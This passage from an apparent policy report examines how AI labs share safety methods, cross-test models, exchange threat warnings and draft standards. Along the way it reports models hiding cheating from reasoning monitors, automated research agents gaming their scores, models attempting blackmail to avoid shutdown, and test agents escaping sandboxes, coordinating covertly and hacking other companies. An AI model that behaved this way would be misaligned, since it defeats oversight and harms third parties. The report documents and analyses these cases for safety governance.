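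Anwar, a Cambridge researcher, and co-workers have since tried to repair the damage. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its reasoning is informative about its answer. For each question, they sample several pairs of reasoning and answer, and score each pair by

log (probability of the answer after its own reasoning ÷ average probability of that answer after each of the sampled reasonings)

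divided by the length of the answer. If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average, the score before that division is log 4. If any of the reasonings would have led to the answer equally well, the score is zero. Training concentrates on the least informative cases, and a penalty discourages the model from giving its words private meanings.

They tried this on a small open model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide it. A monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating before the repair and 37.4% after it, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. A lab using the method would have to reward the model's reasoning itself, which OpenAI's policy forbids, although the method never shows the model what a monitor looks for.

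### What labs gain by sharing

Copying a method takes very little work compared with inventing it. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released what Axios calls the largest open set of interpretability tools, which let researchers look at what happens inside a model. A lab with a small safety team can use these tools without having to build its own. Sharing a method also helps protect the lab that developed it from the mistakes of less careful rivals.

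Running a method can still take a lot of computing power. TNW puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's monitoring of its own systems at 20%, and a rival that copied the software would also need the computing power to run it. Some labs also make their safety measures conditional on what others do. Google DeepMind warns in its 2025 safety framework, quoted in AISafety.info's *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), that the framework's adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

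Publication also lets outsiders check the work. After OpenAI disclosed its training error, Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examined the evidence that monitorability had survived. OpenAI had found the error with a new automated system that also scanned its earlier training runs. Other labs could now look for the same mistake in their own runs.

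### Methods found by AI agents

Sharing would matter less if each lab could cheaply find its own methods. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested AI agents on reducing ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks.

For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature and then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, wrote it up, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. It could see the other agents' results and extend their code. A separate program scored the methods, so the agents never saw the test questions. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability.

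The best method for each fault also worked on a test that the agents had not been told about, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The best method for deception closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while human ideas closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The human ideas came from 28 experienced researchers and covered seven of the ten faults. The agents outperformed the best human ideas after 6.4 hours on average.

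An agent cost about $4 an hour in AI fees, and the researchers were paid $150. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960 per fault, plus the cost of the chips. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that the earlier weak-supervision experiment cost about $18,000. Wen, Qiu and colleagues released the experiment's code in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.

The comparison favors the agents because people could not revise their submitted ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts per fault, some of which will have been lucky. The ability check was also coarse. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but the methods still passed because the check's samples were too small to confirm a drop of that size.

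A more basic limit is that the agents need something to measure. When they trained against only one benchmark, their gains did not carry over. Rare or newly discovered faults have no benchmarks at all, and some serious faults may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. Chen and colleagues worry that safety research could therefore improve more slowly than capability research, where feedback is easier to get. They also did not test whether the fixes still work after extensive further training on other tasks.

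People also still need to read the results. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that reran the same model to get a higher score by chance. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the research group Arcadia Impact. It reports that a single run produces a couple of hundred batches of jargon-heavy output, and that researchers who read them often form wrong impressions.

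Methods for fixing known, measurable faults are becoming easy to develop, at least for small models, but good tests and people who can judge the results remain scarce. A lab may soon help its rivals more by sharing a well-built test for a new fault than by sharing another way to fix an old one.

Cheap methods also depend on researchers having shared earlier work. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial literature review from their sycophancy experiment, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Removing the forum where agents saw one another's results lowered it from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the sizes of these drops are uncertain. But 98% of the agents' sycophancy methods followed one published approach, and the agents would have had less to build on if its inventors had kept it private.

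### Arguments for keeping methods private

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a famous example of capability spillover. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training then rewards the first model for producing answers of that kind. Researchers developed the method to align models with what people want, but it also made the models much more useful. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) calls it key to training the early AI assistants and says that OpenAI's progress on alignment has generally been "very intertwined" with general progress.

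However, spillover varies a lot between methods. The methods that Chen's agents found made models somewhat worse at following instructions, so a rival would have little reason to use them to improve capability. A test like Petri doesn't improve a model by itself. Labs can share methods and tests like these first, and look harder at methods that also improve the product. Even those may be worth sharing if they prevent enough harm, though labs would use part of the gain to move faster, as in Gan's model.

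Sharing some safety methods would reveal trade secrets, because explaining how to make a model safe may require explaining how the lab trained it. A lab can often avoid this by sharing a test for safety instead of the training details, or by publishing a version of the method that works on open models. The receiving lab then has to do more of the adaptation itself.

Safety can also be a selling point, which gives labs a reason to withhold safety research. *On closed-door AI safety research* calls deliberate withholding "safety hoarding" and suggests that a lab might do it to be known as the only safe lab, to gain an advantage if stricter laws arrive, or to hide a breakthrough that would be expensive to implement. Labs have less reason to hoard if customers and recruits reward them for publishing, as Amodei says they do. The incentive to hoard is strongest for methods whose effects buyers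 notice directly, such as one that stops a coding model from faking its test results.

Publishing a defence can also help attackers. A detailed description of a filter for weapons questions is useful to anyone trying to get past it, so some details are better passed privately to other labs. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that a partner in a joint project could plant a hidden weakness in shared software, and suggests developing such software in the open and paying people to find flaws. Redwood warns that training on examples that resemble a test can teach models to recognise tests, so labs also need to keep some test scenarios secret even when the tool that runs them is public.

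A method that every lab uses can also fail at all of them at once. Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous behaviour. Only 1% gets past both if their mistakes are independent, but up to 10% can if they share a blind spot. At 10%, the second safeguard catches nothing that the first missed, though it still increases confidence.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI-run research could convince people that a badly misaligned model is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive them. It explains that errors in the findings tend to coincide because the findings rest on common assumptions and the agents share weights and training data. If researchers treat such findings as independent, they will be too confident even when no single result is wrong.

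Labs that rely on reading models' reasoning could share a failure of this kind. Pachocki calls the technique OpenAI's primary bet for checking whether alignment training has worked, but writes that the company can rely on it less and less. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing anything down. They also mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers do have to supervise those messages. According to Redwood, Anthropic relies on the technique much less, so the two labs would not both lose their main safeguard if it stopped working.

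Labs that keep their safety methods secret can still adopt similar ones without knowing it, and then miss one another's warnings. Sharing several methods, with evidence of where each fails, does more than secrecy to keep safeguards independent. For this reason, Astra's results are useful to other labs even though they are discouraging.

### Who decides what counts as safety

A promise to share safety findings covers only what counts as "safety", and at present the lab that made the finding usually decides what does. That lab has an incentive to classify safety findings as product secrets when it wants an advantage, and also to seek credit for ordinary product improvements by calling them safety work.

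*Safetywashing* (2024) offers a way to check whether a safety benchmark measures something distinct from general capability. It combined models' results on ordinary ability tests into one capability score, then examined how closely each safety benchmark tracked that score. About half were closely tied to general ability or training compute, including many for alignment and truthfulness. Benchmarks for bias and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) were much less closely tied. A safety result can still have value when the correlation is high, but a better score may then reflect a more capable model rather than any particular safety work.

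Bucknall and colleagues ask whether sharing a finding would advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival more than the lab that shares it, expose sensitive information, or create a chance for sabotage. These questions are more useful than asking whether the finding counts as safety. The researchers were writing about rival countries, and they judged written protocols and ways of verifying claims about AI systems easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations. For companies in the same country, national secrets matter less and commercial secrets matter more.

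Even broad agreement tends to exempt business secrets. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) lists more than 100 contributors, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta and from the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. It calls research on managing AI's risks "an area of mutual interest", at least outside sensitive intellectual property, but does not say who decides what is sensitive. An outside reviewer would judge this with less bias than the lab that owns a finding, but the lab would first have to show the reviewer the finding in confidence.

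### What labs withhold in 2026

OpenAI has hidden its models' raw reasoning from users since its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Pachocki says this was mainly to protect the reasoning from pressure to look acceptable, and secondarily to stop others from training their models on it. Because of the first concern, Korbak and colleagues did not recommend making reasoning public. Secrecy here can serve both safety and business, and outsiders cannot easily tell which mattered more to OpenAI.

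Model designs are harder to share because companies want to keep more efficient designs from their competitors. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), the public learned from The Information that Astra reportedly uses recurrent depth, a technique that leaves part of a model's reasoning unwritten. The joint paper suggested that developers document any decision to deploy a design without readable reasoning. OpenAI says it is confident that changes to the design did not cause Astra's drop in monitorability, but other labs would need details of the design to check that.

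Similar concerns limit the sharing of evidence about the pace of research. Anthropic redacted parts of an assessment by the evaluator METR, saying they could help other developers speed up.

Nobody outside the labs knows how much safety research they keep private. Labs could share some of it with each other without publishing it, and *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that the Frontier Model Forum might provide a channel. Outsiders would find this channel as hard to judge as the forum's existing exchanges, and it would not help developers outside the forum, including the Chinese companies whose researchers contributed to the Singapore document.

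## Testing each other's models and reporting threats

A lab can learn from a rival's failures without learning how the rival trains its models. It can run its own safety tests on the rival's model, or the rival can warn it when something goes wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic tried testing each other's models in the summer of 2025. Frontier Model Forum members have had an agreement to share information about threats since March 2025.

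### The 2025 exchange

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran internal safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested the same four OpenAI models. Of these, o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought. The Claude models can work with or without one, and OpenAI mostly left their reasoning on.

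OpenAI accessed the Claude models through the public API, the interface that paying developers use. Each lab relaxed some of its models' external safeguards so that the tests would measure how the models themselves behaved. The main source here for Anthropic's half of the exercise is *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report.

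| Test | Tester | What happened in it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction conflicts | OpenAI | Simulated users tried to extract a password from the model's hidden instructions | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000 |
| Jailbreaks | OpenAI | 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways | The reasoning models mostly resisted; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave way more often |
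| Hallucination | OpenAI | Factual questions, with no access to the web | Claude models declined up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors |
| Scheming | OpenAI | 13 tasks that tempted the model to cheat or lie, each run 100 times | Almost no difference between the two companies |
| Misuse | Anthropic | Simulated users asked for help with drugs, bioweapons and terrorist attacks | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped much more readily than o3 or the Claude models |
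| Sycophancy | Anthropic | Long conversations, some with users who held delusional beliefs | Every model showed some; Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 endorsed delusions most often |

OpenAI had built the scheming tasks with Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. In one, an agent promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that using it would give a much better outcome. In another, an agent gets an impossible programming job, and the test checks whether it falsely reports success.

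Anthropic relied more on automation. Agents built on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with the models, and an investigator agent examined each model 50 times, for about 100 turns each. Anthropic also wrote some scenarios by hand. Every model from both companies would attempt blackmail to avoid being shut down if given a clear opportunity and a strong incentive.

Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most measures. A lab that only wanted to embarrass a competitor would be unlikely to publish that, so the result is some evidence that the exercise was fair.

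### What each lab learned

The usual argument for cross-lab evaluation is that it catches what a lab's own tests miss. By OpenAI's account, it caught little of that kind. Anthropic's results mostly matched problems that OpenAI was already working on, such as sycophancy and help with misuse. OpenAI did value some of Anthropic's stranger scenarios, on subjects such as spirituality and whistleblowing, because they covered ground that its own tests didn't prioritise. (A company has little reason to advertise its blind spots, so its public report may understate them.)

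OpenAI found that both Claude models were most vulnerable to requests in the past tense. For example, they would refuse to say how to promote racism but would describe how people had done it. OpenAI's o3 resisted such requests better. Opus 4 also schemed more with reasoning on than off, which is some evidence against the view that reasoning makes models safer.

OpenAI also noticed that deception was easier to spot in o3's reasoning than in Opus 4's. When o3 was going to lie, its chain of thought typically included an explicit plan to do so, whereas Opus 4's often lacked words associated with deception even while the model was deceiving. Few others could have made this comparison, because OpenAI hides its models' raw reasoning from users.

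The exchange also exposed faults in the tests. OpenAI's automatic grader gave the Claude models slightly lower scores than o3 and o4-mini on jailbreak tests. OpenAI staff read many of the failures and concluded that grader errors explained most of the gap. The grader accepted flat refusals but often failed answers that steered the user toward something harmless. In one case, a simulated landlord asked for a professional-sounding way to keep out families, old people and people with disabilities. Opus 4 replied with lawful criteria for choosing tenants, and the grader counted this as a successful jailbreak. The grader made such mistakes with every model, but more often with Claude.

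### Why the scores can't rank the models

OpenAI warned against treating its results as a like-for-like comparison, partly because some tests used conversations that people had found by looking for ways to fool particular OpenAI models. OpenAI replayed those conversations word for word to Claude.

Suppose two models each fail on 5% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. A tester tries 1,000 prompts on the first model and keeps the 50 it fails on. The second model fails on only two or three of those 50, so it looks far safer even though the two are equally vulnerable. OpenAI had developed nearly all its scheming tasks against its own smaller reasoning models, so the tie between the two companies' models on that test may make Claude look safer than it is.

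The labs also had no common settings. In another of OpenAI's tests, the model had to tutor a student in maths without giving away the answer. OpenAI's models accept a "developer message", an extra layer of instructions from the business that deploys them. With this message, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. Claude had no equivalent, so OpenAI left the message out of the comparison, and OpenAI's older models did worse than they might in a real product.

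Anthropic's set-up may have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage too. Most of its tests gave models their tools through plain text, which isn't the method OpenAI recommends, and Claude models did much of the scoring. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying it left out o3-pro because the model was "not compatible with the API that our tooling best supports".

Even if the labs agreed on the settings, they would still have to agree on how to score the answers. On one set of factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers, r, but o3 attempted far more questions. Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses k points. A model's total score is then r − k times its number of wrong answers, so the model that answers more questions scores higher if k is smaller than r and lower if k is larger. The ranking depends on how bad a false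 answer is compared with an unhelpful one, which the two labs had not settled.

A more serious limit is that both labs tested only released models, so the results came too late to delay those models' launches. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 by the time they appeared. Government testers have had earlier access. The UK AI Security Institute examined a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

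### The second round

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to test each other's models again. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* first reported the talks, and 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* summarises the terms. The agreement would have been legally binding and would have given each company API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones. Each company promised not to keep the other's data.

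The companies then dropped the plan. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, writes that it had reached the contract stage and that the reasons for dropping it are unknown. Ehsan, who writes for an investment site and relies on a second-hand summary of the reporting, offers some guesses: a tester learns where a rival's model fails, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation.

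These dangers seem modest for models already on sale, since any customer can probe them. Liability looks like a better explanation. Elon Musk, who has proposed a similar scheme, said that "the liability in that case would be enormous" if a lab released a model after a rival had warned about it. That gives the lab a strong reason to fix the fault, but it also gives its lawyers a reason to prefer that nobody writes the warning down. Ehsan concludes that cross-testing can't stay voluntary, because a lab that stays out avoids a written record of such warnings. That may go too far, given that both labs volunteered in 2025 and published their findings.

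One-sided testing has meanwhile expanded. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) tested at least 14 models in simulations designed to provoke harmful behaviour in AI agents. The models came from Anthropic itself, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A lab can run such tests on any model it can buy access to, but without an agreement it can't count on the rival to relax safeguards, explain odd results or respond to them.

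The labs' newer plans give more of the testing to third parties. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would test models before release. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies behind the White House Accord have promised to hire external auditors by 31 December. The companies' commitments with deadlines don't include testing each other's models or sharing incident reports. Using an auditor or embedded evaluator removes most of the worry about trade secrets, but the labs lose the chance to have a competitor's best testers attack their models.

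### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is the main channel for warnings between labs. Meserole (2026), its executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that the Forum still had six member firms: its four founders, Amazon and Meta. Its staff also lead work on biological risks, cyber risks, AI security and the labs' safety frameworks.

The founders gave the Forum the job of building a trusted channel when they launched it in July 2023. It announced an agreement on 28 March 2025, 20 months later. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that the members' experts and lawyers spent about a year working out the scope. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* and Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members can share three kinds of information:

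- Vulnerabilities, which are flaws that someone could exploit in a model or its safeguards. Examples are jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
- Threats, meaning attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it. A member might describe who is behind an attack, or how it works.
- Capabilities of concern, which could cause harm on a large scale. These include helping to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and acting autonomously.

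Member firms share this information with one another voluntarily. The Forum reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this has helped them make their models safer, but outsiders can't check these claims.

Slides by the Frontier Model Forum distinguish information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company tells an authority about an event within a set time, and from incident response, the work of containing the damage. The 2025 agreement is about information sharing and doesn't oblige a member to tell anyone that its own model has caused harm.

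### Warnings about copied models

The best-documented use of the channel concerns distillation, in which a company sends a rival's model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. A distilled model can reach 80–90% of a frontier model's performance with much less computing power, according to The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors*.

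In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced that they were using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese distillation campaigns, along with information on who was breaking their terms of service. The account comes from *Frontier Model Forum*, a commentary that cites Bloomberg.

The labs had a practical reason to pool this information. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies that ran distillation campaigns, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. These companies extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models, and they spread their requests over several providers and routes so that no single provider would detect the campaign. A lab that sees only its own share of the traffic may find nothing unusual, so labs have a better chance of recognising a campaign if they compare suspicious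 accounts.

Distillation is an easy case, however, because the culprit is an outsider, every member stands to lose money, and a lab that reports an attack admits no fault of its own. The April announcement shows that competitors can pass each other sensitive information quickly when they share a commercial interest. It is much weaker evidence of whether a lab would report that its own model had done something dangerous.

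### The Hugging Face incident

That harder case arose in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, so the other labs knew by then at the latest. Any earlier warning through the Forum would have been confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the channel worked.

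Anthropic had a similar failure. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both companies reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. Depending on the dates, a prompt private warning from the lab that noticed first might have helped the other.

Much of the useful public information about the OpenAI case came from an outside investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers. Other labs can use these details to check whether their own isolated agents can leave each other messages, and whether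 their tests give agents a reason to look for the scoring rules.

The Forum's agreement does not cover such an event well. Its "threats" are things people do to models, but here the models were the attackers. A member could report the agents' hacking ability or autonomy as a capability of concern, but the most important lesson was about a faulty test environment. The abandoned testing deal would not have helped much either, because it covered only commercial models and this failure happened inside the lab.

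The changes that outsiders can see since July mostly concern scrutiny, such as the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI and the auditors that the accord requires. It would be much harder for them to see whether a rival has also rebuilt the containment around its test agents. OpenAI's experience may not encourage other labs to be open. California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). OpenAI could hardly have kept a break-in at another company secret for long, but a lab that catches its agents before they reach anyone else can keep quiet, and the lawsuit gives it another reason to do so.

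### What makes airlines and banks report

OpenAI's Chris Lehane has pointed to aviation as an industry where companies have long helped each other with safety, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施* (2026). That cooperation took more than goodwill. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

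The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over handling the reports. Its staff remove identifying details from each report, then send out alerts and publish the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

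American banks have shared warnings about cyberattacks since 1999 through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a member-owned non-profit. Members can submit warnings anonymously. Colour labels show how widely recipients may share a warning, from red (only the people who received it) to clear (anyone). A 2015 law protected companies from lawsuits for sharing technical signs of an attack, and barred regulators from using that information to punish them. Congress let the law lapse for several weeks in late 2025 before renewing it temporarily.

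| What encourages reporting | Airline staff | Banks | Frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from punishment | Usually, for unintentional violations reported in time | By law, for sharing technical signs of an attack | No equivalent for a lab's own failures |
| Anonymity | NASA removes identifying details | A member can hide its name among thousands | Hard to achieve among six members |
| A neutral host | NASA, which neither flies airliners nor punishes pilots | A non-profit that members own | The Forum, a non-profit that its members support |
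| Who gets the warning | The whole industry, and the public | Members, and others where the label allows | Member firms |

The labs' channel looks most like the banks' and, like theirs, should work best for news of attacks by outsiders. Aviation is the better model for reporting a lab's own mistakes, and the main thing the labs lack by comparison is protection from punishment. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) wrote in May that responsible sharing needs clearer frameworks and protections. Lawyers are also debating whether warnings between competitors need protection from antitrust law. Lehane thinks the three labs can coordinate on safety without an exemption, while Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to remove the legal uncertainty.

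Immunity could shield a careless lab from lawsuits by the people it harms. The aviation rule limits this risk by excluding accidents. Under a similar rule for AI, a lab could still be sued over a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but it could safely report an escape it stopped in time. Such near-misses are also the incidents the public is least likely to hear about otherwise.

Anonymity is harder to copy, because if one of six labs describes how a new model behaved, the other five can probably guess whose model it was. But NASA's reports come from individual pilots, controllers and mechanics, not from airlines. A scheme that took reports from a lab's engineers could hide which of several thousand employees wrote a report, even if everyone could guess the employer. It would also make it harder for a company to keep a near-miss secret, so the labs might resist it.

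The host would also need to work with companies outside the Forum, whose members do not include xAI, any Chinese developer or Hugging Face, the victim in July. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI threat "fusion centre", American agencies' term for an office that combines intelligence from many sources. A government centre could reach companies that the Forum leaves out, but aviation's experience suggests keeping it separate from any agency that can fine the labs. NASA's system opened about 16 months after the Dulles crash, and the banks' centre opened about a year after a presidential directive called for such bodies. The Forum took 20 months to reach a voluntary agreement among its own members.

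## Writing common safety standards

Under a common standard, labs agree in advance on how to respond to a warning, rather than each deciding for itself after receiving one.

Standards tend to develop in steps. For example, one carmaker might start crash-testing its prototypes before selling them. Others copy the practice, and the industry agrees in principle that a car should protect its passengers. That agreement means little until somebody defines a measurement for it, such as the load on a dummy's chest in a crash at a set speed. Then somebody other than the maker has to check the result, and the maker has to face consequences for failing.

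AI developers have shared wording, and in some places they also face penalties. What they mostly lack is the measurement in between.

### From one lab's policy to a shared outline

In 2023 the evaluator METR proposed that developers write down which abilities would make a model too dangerous for their existing safeguards, and what they would do once a model had them. Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish such policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve companies had published one by December 2025.

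| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Some form of internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Set times for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
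| Tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

All twelve companies promise oversight and updates, which is unsurprising because these promises commit them to very little. Fewer promise to stop development when safeguards are not ready, and xAI and Amazon are among those that don't. The last row may matter most, because every threshold depends on what testers conclude a model can do. If they give the model poor tools or only one attempt, they may conclude that it can't do something it can.

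Even so, the idea spread fast. Two years after Anthropic's first policy, versions of it were in a European code and a Californian law.

### One danger, four thresholds

The counts also make the policies look more alike than they are. Most labs, for example, have a threshold for help with biological weapons but define it differently. METR collected these definitions from four of them.

| Lab and level | Who gets help | What the help lets them do | Compared with |
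|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, "CBRN-3" | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and deploy it | Not stated |
| OpenAI, "High" | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | The tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, "uplift level 1" | Groups with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |
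| Microsoft, "High" | People with some scientific education, for known threats; experts, for new ones | Develop and deliver the weapon | Not stated |

Suppose a model could help a science graduate create a known threat but not deploy it. The model would cross OpenAI's threshold, but probably not Anthropic's or Microsoft's, which also mention deployment or delivery. Under Google DeepMind's definition, someone would first have to estimate the expected harm. The four labs could therefore get the same test results for the same model and honestly reach different verdicts.

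The thresholds for automated AI research differ just as much, and they matter more for recursive self-improvement. In the versions that METR compared, Anthropic's upper threshold was roughly double the 2018–2024 pace, or two years of progress in one. One of OpenAI's two tests for its "Critical" level was producing a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's policy referred to a substantial acceleration but gave no figure. A lab working at three times its old pace would have passed Anthropic's threshold but fallen well short of that OpenAI test.

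The policies of Meta, xAI and Nvidia did not list automated AI research as a danger. All three companies have since signed the White House Accord.

To turn these wordings into a common test, the labs would have to choose a baseline year, agree on what counts as progress and let somebody see their internal records. Sharing the records is probably the hardest part, because a lab's research pace is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has already redacted evidence about its own pace.

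### What the law requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show their compliance in some other way.

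The Code comes closer than any other AI standard to requiring a measurable test. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk for each serious danger, based on what the model can do. But each company defines its own levels, so two companies can both comply and still disagree about the same model's risk.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, has the same gap. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, including its thresholds for catastrophic risk. This turns the promise made in Seoul into a legal duty, and a company that breaks its framework can be fined. However, it is hard to show that a company has broken a vague framework, so the law may put companies that make precise promises at greater risk of a fine.

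New York and Illinois have passed laws of their own. New York's, which the governor signed in December 2025, broadly follows California's but gives companies 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a serious incident. Together, these laws set a common minimum for labs that operate across the United States, which must publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents.

The penalties vary widely. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company in the law's top tier, where revenue exceeds $500 million. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that could be $300 million, enough to affect a decision about when to release a model.

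### Talks among three labs

OpenAI's Chris Lehane disclosed the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 15 September 2026, but he didn't announce any rule the three had agreed on. Neither of the other companies immediately commented, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Lehane also said OpenAI would support bipartisan bills on catastrophic risks: "Whatever we can get through."

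This suggests that OpenAI doesn't see private coordination as a replacement for law. But it had little prospect of getting a law soon. Congress was about to leave Washington until after the November elections, and President Trump had dismissed existential fears about AI as "a hoax" the day before. The most concrete plan from the same three companies is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, whose benchmarks would determine which models need evaluation. If the authority also wrote common tests, it would take on a step that the Code and the state laws leave to each company.

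### The White House Accord

Two weeks after Lehane's announcement, on 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed a two-page document at the White House. It is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Anthropic's Amodei, xAI's Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon, which have both published safety policies, did not sign.

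webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out much of the text. Each company commits itself to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and they should stop models from hacking into other systems.
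2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

The clause on hacking came after Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments. Mascellino notes that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents.

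The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models improve. They accepted that, over time, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Whether competition law allows such meetings is a separate question.

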